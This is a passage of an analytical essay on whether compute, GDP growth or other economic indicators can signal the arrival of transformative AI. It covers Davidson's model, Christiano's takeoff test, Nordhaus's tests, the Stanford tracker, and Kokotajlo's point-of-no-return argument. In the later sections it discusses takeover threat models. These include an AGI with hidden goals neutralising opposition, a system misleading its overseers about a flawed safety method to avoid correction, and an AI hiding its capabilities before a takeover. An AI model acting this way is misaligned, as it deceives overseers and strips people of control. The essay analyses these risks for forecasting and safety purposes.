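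In Davidson's full model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with automation. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges instead of single best guesses, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's original median, although he used the same distribution for how much compute AGI needs.

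In this model, research can speed up far more than the economy does. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional machines or buildings would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. A forecaster who watched only GDP would miss most of the speedup in research.

Davidson's model includes a "wake-up", after which AI investment grows much faster. His best guess put this around 2034, but the faster growth has already begun. When he wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

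Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI when measured growth rates replace the original ones. He notes that this matches current opinion. In his 2023 post, he suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer looks sensible, which is also a reason to be wary of the 2030 date. Using measured growth rates reduces this concern, but the 10,000-fold gap is still a guess.

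### One training run or all the chips

"Compute" can mean the operations in a single training run, everything a company uses for research, what it uses to serve customers, or all the AI chips in the world. Cotra and Davidson focus on the largest training run. That was a good choice for most of the history of OpenAI's GPT models, because each generation used far more training compute than the one before.

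GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before, and another step of that size would have required 10^27 FLOP, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. OpenAI instead took a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage when developers train a model to reason and follow instructions after it has learned to predict text. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

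A forecaster who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would therefore have recorded a decline with GPT-5 in August 2025, while one who tracked the whole company's compute would have recorded growth. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. GPT-5 is therefore a serious problem for using training compute as a yearly measure, but a much smaller one for the idea that AI progress depends on compute.

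The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. This makes training runs of equal size hard to compare, because the company that discovers a method also has to pay for the failed experiments, while a competitor that learns what worked can get a similar model for a fraction of the cost.

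OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI. Inference spending used to reflect sales more than capability. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI found that their answers improve predictably as they use more compute at this stage. A model's performance can therefore vary with how much its user is willing to pay, even though its training compute stays the same.

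Counting all the world's AI chips removes the need to decide which operations matter, but it combines very different uses. Epoch AI estimates that the total has reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Companies that train no frontier models could make the total grow quickly. The total is a better measure of how much AI the world could run at once.

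Even for that purpose, a count of operations is imperfect. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations that chips could perform grew 2.6-fold, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running an agent also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Adjusting for these means deciding how much each matters, which removes some of the simplicity that made compute attractive compared with GDP.

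### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators also use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and algorithms can make a small model outperform an older large one, and a threshold on training misses gains from extra compute at inference. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when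 they can't yet test the model's capabilities. Using compute as a filter answers most of Hooker's objections well, because a filter can misrank some models as long as it catches the dangerous ones. But a fixed threshold also catches more models every year. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

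## The case for faster growth as the sign that advanced AI has arrived

Compute and cumulative output both track what goes into AI. Forecasters who watch the growth rate look for an effect of AI instead, a large and lasting acceleration in world output.

### Christiano's barometer

Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano argued that incredibly powerful AI would have many consequences, including a simple one, much faster growth in world output. He thought growth was a good barometer for the others, such as large military advantages.

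He also argued that weaker AI will come first. Before anyone has AI that can double world output in a year, people will have AI that can raise it by, say, 50% in a year, and he expected the second to precede the first by years rather than months. Growth would then rise visibly, in stages. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, says the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

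The military part of the claim is harder to defend, because a cyberattack can bring a large advantage while adding almost nothing to output. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both think AI could become decisive before it shows up in GDP. The claim is stronger for weapons production, since a country whose AI can design and build weapons much faster could probably build most other things faster too, which would raise its output.

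By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19^4 ≈ 2.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% |
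| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose that growth is 12%, 18%, 27% and 40% in four successive years and then reaches 100%. Output rises 2.35-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% before the year of 100% growth, output rises by only 55% in those four years and the takeoff is fast. Even then people get some warning, because a year of 30% growth would be unlike anything in modern history.

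The word "slow" is a little misleading, because in a slow takeoff AI has a big effect on the economy sooner, before that effect becomes overwhelming. That makes a slow takeoff hard to combine with a very early date for powerful AI. If world output were to double in 2031 alone, a slow takeoff would require it to have doubled already between 2026 and 2030. If growth in 2027 is the 3.4% that the IMF forecasts, output would have to grow by about 25% a year in 2028, 2029 and 2030. Someone who expects AI to double the economy in 2031 should probably expect a fast takeoff.

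### Has the world economy ever taken off fast?

In a study for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for precedents. He generalised the test to any length of time by asking whether each doubling of world output in n years came after an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. He used estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions.

The clearer one is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. It took 1,000 years, and no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. The other is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which took 6,000 years and coincides with the beginning of farming. The records before it are so sparse that Kokotajlo had to extrapolate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace a doubling would take about 45,000 years, well above the test's threshold of 24,000.

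The 300 years after 1300 are nearly a third exception. World output doubled in that time, after not doubling in the previous 1,200 years. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and it had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period that ended in 1200.

The industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff. In Christiano's list of doublings since AD 0, none is more than three times as fast as the one before it. So a fast takeoff would be a sharper break than anything in the last 5,000 years, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to think it unlikely. The two exceptions to this pattern depend on guesses about prehistoric output, but if those guesses are right, the economy has taken off fast at least once, when people began to farm.

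### When AI output adds to human output

A later online post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, argues that AI can develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test. It splits the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects GDP until AI is close to transformative. GDP would then jump even though the technology had progressed slowly.

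One reply under the post works through the arithmetic. Its writer refers to the original takeoff post as his own and recalls that he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in it, so he is almost certainly Christiano. (The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance at about a third.)

He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. He also assumes that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year. Year 0 is the year AI catches up with people.

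| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output doubles in the single year when AI goes from 100% to about 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, it rises from 90 to 200, which is also more than a doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If human output didn't grow at all, the four-year rise would be about 98%, slightly less than a doubling.

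The result is sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only about half as much as people do. Total output has risen by only two thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano puts the line between slow and fast takeoff at roughly a tripling each year. He thought AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote, although later in the piece he guesses at anything from a doubling to a quadrupling.

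He now gives a fast takeoff a 40–50% chance, up from 30%. Nearly all of that probability is on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gives less than 10% to the much more abrupt ones that some of his critics expect. Scenarios just on either side of the boundary look almost the same, so his revision is smaller than it sounds.

He lists several reasons why the real takeoff should be slower than in the table:

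- People and AI systems complement each other, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. If AI is good at short tasks and people handle the long ones, that may be enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow. He gives this about a 30% chance.
- Chips and large experiments are inputs to AI research too, and they grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research.
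- Rapidly rising investment accounts for part of AI's current growth, and investment is harder to multiply once it has reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other considerations point to a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on AI research, though few people do. If half of all AI labour went into this research, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Adding more AI systems brings in little money today, but Christiano expects that to change as they improve. Their economic value could then rise sharply shortly before AI becomes transformative, even if the technology improves steadily.

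Much of this depends on how valuable AI research is compared with other work. Christiano concludes that takeoff will probably look fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others. This makes output a less useful measure of progress, since careful statisticians could disagree about what it shows. He thinks AI revenue will probably settle the question. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI is transformative, he considers a slow takeoff very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer will depend on how much people value speculative investments in AGI.

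In the same discussion, someone who considers complementarity small enough to ignore agrees that a slow takeoff would be likely if that view is wrong. The disagreement is largely about how much the tasks that still need people would slow the rest of the economy.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Christiano's test gives a result only once output has doubled. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether information technology and AI are about to push the economy past a point after which growth keeps accelerating. He concluded that this singularity "is not near".

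The argument in Nordhaus's 2017 draft of the paper starts from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. If it is 1.25 and computers become 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 12.5% more computers per worker, so their spending on computers rises relative to wages even though each computer costs less. With an elasticity below 1, spending on computers falls as they get cheaper, and progress in computing matters less and less to the economy.

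When the elasticity stays above 1 and computers keep improving, capital's share of income approaches 100%. Labour then no longer limits production, and growth follows

growth of output = h + s · (Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because capital keeps improving, Y/K rises at the rate h as well. Suppose h is 10%, s is 20% and Y/K starts at 0.3. Growth is 16% at first, 22% after seven years and 34% after fourteen. The growth rate rises even though capital never improves by more than 10% a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, which has an elasticity of 1.25 and starts from an economy where labour still matters, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

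He derived tests from this model and applied them to American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s and much slower growth since 1970 | Negative |
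| Rising share of income going to capital | An increase of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow decline relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | An increase, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth missing from official figures | No broad speedup in industries outside information technology | Negative |

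The last test concerns productivity in the industries that buy computers. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the unmeasured improvement would appear as productivity growth in those industries, because companies would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus did not find that growth.

He also considered whether consumers could speed up growth by moving their spending toward goods that get cheaper fast. American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929 show that people have instead moved a small share of their budgets away from such goods, which slows growth in consumption by about 0.1% a year.

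For the two positive tests, he estimated how long the trend would take to reach a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take even longer to reach a singularity.

Those dates deserve little weight. Nordhaus calls this kind of projection primitive, and his model doesn't predict straight lines, because capital accumulates faster and faster as growth picks up. The data also predate the AI systems that make the question interesting today. The tests are more useful as a list of things to keep checking, which is how he hoped people would use them.

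### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does this checking with its "Takeoff Tracker", launched in June 2026, which follows twelve indicators for the United States. *Tracking the economic singularity* explains how the lab adapted Nordhaus's list. The lab kept productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also left out productivity growth that the official accounts miss, because by definition no regular series measures it, though the aim is to add an estimate later.

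Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a singularity. The lab dropped this measure because it thinks the ratio would eventually fall, as each unit of capital produced more and more. Part of this disagreement may come from how they measure capital. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital. Without that adjustment, the same boom could show up as a falling ratio.

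Among the indicators the lab added, the real interest rate is unusual because it could rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. Another new indicator measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that pays for capital instead of labour, counting every stage of the supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human work at any stage.

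For each indicator, the lab compares recent data with a simulated distribution:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of high readings to follow high readings.
2. It uses this trend to simulate many alternative histories and fits a new trend to each one, because the original estimate could be off.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stopped rising or falling in 2010 and had only fluctuated around that level since.
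4. It checks where the actual average over the past year falls among the simulated ones.

A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of takeoff. From the 80th to the 95th percentile the evidence is mild, and at or below the 20th it is contradictory. Everything else is neutral. The readings in June 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
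| Mild (3) | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (7) | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in output per hour of work; 10-year real interest rate; capital's share of electronics along the supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy consumption |
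| Contradictory (0) | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last updated on 10 August, still gives the same counts of seven, three and two, with readings as of May. The lab, which has renamed the project the "Transformation Tracker", sees no decisive evidence of transformation in the indicators as a whole.

Five positive readings out of twelve are weaker evidence than they may sound. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a one in five chance of a mild or strong reading, so we should expect two or three by luck alone. Several of the indicators also tend to move together. And because the comparison holds everything at its 2010 level, a share that keeps climbing at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab chose this baseline because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. But both of its strong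 readings come from shares that were already climbing long before today's AI systems, so neither shows that AI has changed anything.

The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably comes from factors that were at work before generative AI spread. They also document a boom in data-centre construction, which adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI inside the data centres ever makes other industries more productive. This could confuse a forecaster who reacts to an extra percentage point of growth, but it would be unlikely to confuse one who waits for 19% growth.

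### A bet and a forecast

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the full terms of the wager described earlier about whether American real GDP per person will rise by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The parties agreed to the bet on X in mid-August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it.

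GDP per person counts only human beings, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as well. At 4:1 odds, the side betting on fast growth breaks even with a 20% chance of winning. In practice it may want a much better chance, because it collects only if almost everyone has become much richer, when an extra dollar matters less.

The condition is easier to meet than Christiano's test in one respect, since a single year of 15% growth is enough. But a more gradual boom could fail to meet it. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double, but the fast side would still lose. A win for Moll and Ho would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed to transform the economy.

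The gap of about 3.4 years between AGI and 25% growth comes from 69 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* by July 2026. Christiano expects growth to rise before AI is powerful enough to double output in a year. That is consistent with the forecast, because such AI could be well beyond AGI as Metaculus defines it. But if the forecasters are right, anyone who waits for 25% growth before concluding that AGI has arrived will be more than three years late.

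## The case that economic output misleads about AI progress

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when it becomes too late to do much about AI risk, could easily come years before economic growth speeds up. He wants to forecast that point, and faster growth could be too late a sign of it. The point need not be dramatic. It could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, the day it finishes training one, or some time years earlier, when weaker systems have already sent events in a bad direction. He expects people to lose influence gradually.

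Economic growth might speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know the order, and he thinks this uncertainty is itself a reason not to rely on growth.

### Growth as a result of AI

He first argues that if world growth accelerates, advances in AI will probably be the cause. He doubts that any of the other candidates he considers, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, will speed up the world economy within about twenty years. Robots might, but only once AI gets better at seeing, moving and following instructions. He therefore likens predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from temperature trends.

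This argument counts against forecasts based on Roodman's growth curve. Kokotajlo calculates that Roodman's median date of 2047 for infinite output would put transformative AI at about 2037, but he doesn't think anyone should use the curve that way. He also rejects the opposite inference, that transformative AI is unlikely because growth has been stagnating for decades. Both inferences assume that the growth curve determines when AI arrives.

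The point of no return would also be a result of AI's abilities. Each of the two events has its own requirements and its own delay:

date growth accelerates = date AI can speed up the economy + time to deploy it

date of the point of no return = date AI can bring it about + time it takes to do so

Suppose AI able to speed up the economy exists in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI able to take control exists in 2032 and needs one year to bring about the point of no return. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and growth accelerates in 2036, even though the useful AI came first. If the useful AI takes only two years to spread, growth accelerates in 2032, a year before the point of no return. Kokotajlo says that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. His point is fair, but it doesn't establish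 which event to expect first.

He also describes two possibilities, which he calls a fork. All the skills that matter strategically may arrive together, so that AI goes quickly from being useless for important work to being good at all of it. Growth would then probably accelerate only after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If the skills instead arrive separately, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones.

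The second half of the argument is weaker than the first, because skills can arrive separately but still in a predictable order. If AI that can run factories reliably comes before AI that can seize power, faster growth would be a useful warning. Christiano expects roughly this order, so Kokotajlo also needs reasons to think the dangerous skills, or their effects, could come first.

### Why the point of no return could come first

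One reason economic output can mislead is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Speeding up the whole economy probably means automating many jobs, which requires AI to be cheaper than people. But a single very smart system that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. A government or a large company could pay the $365 million a year this would cost. Running ten thousand copies, equal in number to the workforce of one fairly large company, would cost $3.65 trillion a year, or about 3% of world output.

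Prices would fall, but if better algorithms alone cut them by two thirds each year, they would take a little over eight years to drop from $1 million a day to $100. That delay would be long enough for Kokotajlo's argument, provided that the first dangerous systems are that expensive.

Another reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Companies have to design and test products, build factories, and compete with established firms. One commenter added that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can even reduce output at first, because businesses pay to reorganise before they see much benefit. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo acknowledges that many wars last longer, but he thinks this variation supports his case. It does make the two dates less likely to coincide, though it could make the point of no return later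 as well as earlier.

An AI system whose goals conflict with people's also might not need to conquer anything. It might only have to stop them from correcting it, since its position would then improve with time. Kokotajlo imagines a system whose developers used a defective safety method. The system has to persuade the people in charge that the method worked, which many respected experts may already be telling them. A company that dismisses the risks could have a similar effect by using its AI tools to win the public argument.

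Governments might also keep the technology to themselves. In a cold war between great powers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, and the economy would grow less than was technically possible.

Kokotajlo gives several more scenarios, including one in which research tools improve so fast that by the time the first growth-boosting inventions have spread, someone has already built something much more dangerous. He also observes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. (He later clarified that he meant raising it noticeably, to 9% a year or more.)

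Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth accelerates. But someone who disagrees could also list scenarios, since cheap office assistants, automated factories and faster drug development might each raise growth before AI becomes dangerous. The post makes a good case that the point of no return could come first, but a much weaker case that it "probably" will, as Kokotajlo put it in a later review of the post.

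### Two kinds of slow takeoff

Kokotajlo also objects to defining a slow takeoff by how fast output doubles. He would look at the period before the point of no return and ask how far five conditions hold:

- Smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, rather than all being copies of one model.
- Many more people are worried about the risks.
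- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world is already changing in strange and rapid ways.

The more these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. His definition and Christiano's can disagree in both directions.

In his first scenario, companies invent AI that could boost growth, but it takes years to spread. Meanwhile, weaker systems make large profits, small failures alarm everyone, and many projects compete. Then someone builds an AGI with hidden goals, and it soon neutralises its opposition. AI research speeds up so much that growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although people had years of warning.

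In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds the $10,000-an-hour AGI described earlier. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, and it still has to get around restrictions. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow, although people have little time to prepare.

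These scenarios show that output is an imperfect guide to how much warning people will get, but not how often it would mislead us. Kokotajlo himself expects some correlation between the two definitions. Christiano's test is easier to settle with statistics, so it is better for a bet. Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to what someone preparing for AI needs to know, but two people could easily disagree about whether they hold.

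### Europe before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo's main historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, with ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo thinks it was already too late by then for non-Europeans to do much about European dominance. But on a graph of Roodman's data, output in 1700 still seems to follow the path it had been on since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth took off around 1850.

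A commenter who appears to be Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population figures, which are a rough stand-in for output in this period:

| Population growth per year | World | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold. The usual estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50-fold.

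Kokotajlo responded with a series for world output in which growth reached 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He said he had chosen 1700 because that was when an observer could first reasonably have suspected a new, faster kind of growth, and by then the point of no return had passed.

But longer averages from his own series support Christiano. Output grew by about 0.06% a year in the first millennium, 0.10% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.27% from 1500 to 1700. The growth rate nearly tripled during the centuries of conquest, so "the same trend" was already accelerating sharply. Spain is a better example for Kokotajlo, because its population growth hardly changed in the two centuries after 1500, when it was conquering a large part of the Americas.

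Christiano then put the case in modern terms, saying he wouldn't be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, with the world becoming clearly crazy during the second doubling. Kokotajlo agreed that their views might not differ much, and concluded that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return. He also accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably accelerate there first.

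### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the regulators

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about GDP for a different reason. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy until then. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he has seriously suggested AI could end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars.

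A sufficiently powerful AI, though, wouldn't need governments' permission, so growth could stay normal until AI was able to bypass them. Yudkowsky also expected the most dangerous system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. An AI that planned to take over would have a reason to hide its capabilities, which would keep growth slower than the technology allowed.

Christiano gave several answers:

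- A lot of the economy can improve without new houses or medicines. He mentioned factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block these, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would.
- AI can have a large effect without everyone adopting it. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%.
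- Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so there should be systems in between. He later told Kokotajlo that AI would shorten product development so much that companies could speed up the economy before much better versions appeared.
- Whatever a world-ending system can do, an earlier system could do almost as well. If one AI can improve itself explosively in a day, there should have been one years before that could do it in a month.

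Yudkowsky thought the last answer ignored thresholds. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows if it leads to 1.001. Human brains are not hugely different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution was never trying to make chimpanzees good at science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they will find the easy improvements as they go. That is a good reply to the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't rule out thresholds in AI.

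Christiano has the stronger argument about how regulation affects GDP. Suppose that laws keep AI out of 60% of the economy, and that the other 40% can double in a year without the rest. Total output still rises by 40%. To keep growth below 5%, regulators would have to keep AI out of more than 95% of the economy. Yudkowsky's view is easier to defend if dangerous AI comes so soon after useful AI that even lightly regulated industries have no time to expand, but in that case the speed of AI development matters more than regulation.

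If regulation does hold growth down, AI could still be very useful in other ways. The online post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that people need a term for a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everybody rich. It also argues that whatever keeps AI from building houses probably wouldn't keep it out of safety research. AI might therefore help people deal with AI risk without that help showing up in growth figures.

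Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle the matter, because they expected much the same events until the end. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would count in Christiano's favour, as long as it wasn't a recovery from a pandemic, but Yudkowsky could never collect if he was right. They eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did, but the result provides little evidence about regulation or GDP.

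### Dangerous AI and ordinary growth in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

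Nothing comparable happened to economic growth. The IMF's October forecast of 3.1% for the world in 2026 was lower than its figure for 2025, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) called it "still sluggish". In the United States, the BEA's first estimate, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. A revision raised it to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But quarterly growth varies a lot. The annual rate was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. For 2026 as a whole, the IMF expects American growth of 2.3%.

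AI contributed to this growth largely because companies were building more of it. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics credits a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to depend increasingly on investment in AI, defence and inventories. War also affected the figures. An IMF official quoted by Khaleej Times said world growth would have fallen to 2.5% without measures such as drawing down oil reserves. An extra half a percentage point from work done by AI systems themselves would have been hard to detect in these figures.

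So a dangerous ability appeared while economic growth was still ordinary, at least by OpenAI's assessment of its model. This supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument, that AI can become dangerous before it transforms the economy.

OpenAI's precautions also show how danger can delay the economic benefits. Its safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and could then slow or stop tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In November the company went further and offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, only to approved users. This is a mild form of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described, although the motive is safety instead of rivalry between states.

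The ratings of GPT-6 Cyber are also relevant to Kokotajlo's fork. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. These ratings suggest that strategic skills are arriving separately, but they are only modest evidence because nobody has shown that the thresholds in the three areas are equally hard to reach. Even in cybersecurity, the model solved only 90 of 288 challenges on one test and none of the 15 hardest.

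None of this shows whether people can irreversibly lose control before growth accelerates. Breaking into a computer system does not by itself bring lasting power, because defenders can fix the flaw and the developer can withdraw access to the model or shut it down. To reach a point of no return, an AI system or the people using it would have to keep their advantage despite such responses. But Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass without anyone recognising it, so a year without obvious trouble is only limited reassurance.

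Christiano's forecast is still open too, since it allows AI to be good at hacking while world growth is 3%.

### Using output after these objections

Economic output is most misleading when people use it as reassurance. When Kokotajlo wrote his post, people were telling him that transformative AI had to be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising growth. Others said that anyone who gave it a 50% chance by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025. World growth in 2025 was 3.5%. Anyone who accepted that reasoning should have become much more doubtful about transformative AI by 2032, just as AI was acquiring abilities that its own developer considered critically dangerous. We can't score the 2032 forecast yet, but ordinary growth was clearly a poor reason to assume that AI would remain harmless.

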